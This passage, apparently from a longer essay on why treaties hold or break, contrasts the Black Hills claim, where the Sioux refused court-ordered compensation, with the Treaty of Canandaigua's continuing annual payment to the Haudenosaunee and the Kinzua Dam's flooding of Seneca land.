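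All the conditions that favour a breach were present by then. Power had shifted, the land had proved far more valuable than either side had thought, and many Americans believed that it rightly belonged to people who would mine or farm it. That belief resembles a totalizing view, since under it the Sioux had no claim to land they did not mine or farm.

In 1980, more than a century after the treaty, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation for the Black Hills, about $105 million with interest. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back, and the fund has since grown to more than $1 billion. The winner's courts recognised the losers' claim, but only long after other people had grown rich from the land, and they did not order its return.

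The Treaty of Canandaigua, which the United States signed with the six Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) nations in 1794, has lasted much better. At the time, the US government was fighting other nations in the Ohio country and feared that the Haudenosaunee would join them. In the treaty, the government recognised Haudenosaunee lands, promised never to disturb them, and agreed to provide goods worth $4,500 every year. The military danger disappeared within a few decades, but the government still sends the annual payment, part of it as cloth.

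Congress had little to gain by stopping a payment of $4,500, and inflation has made the payment cheaper over time because the treaty fixed it in dollars. The promise about land was kept less well. New York State acquired much of the land that the treaty had recognised, often without the federal approval that the law required. In the 1960s, the federal government built the Kinzua Dam, which flooded about 10,000 acres of Seneca land and forced hundreds of people to move. The Seneca had sued to stop the dam, relying on the treaty, but the courts held that Congress could override the treaty.
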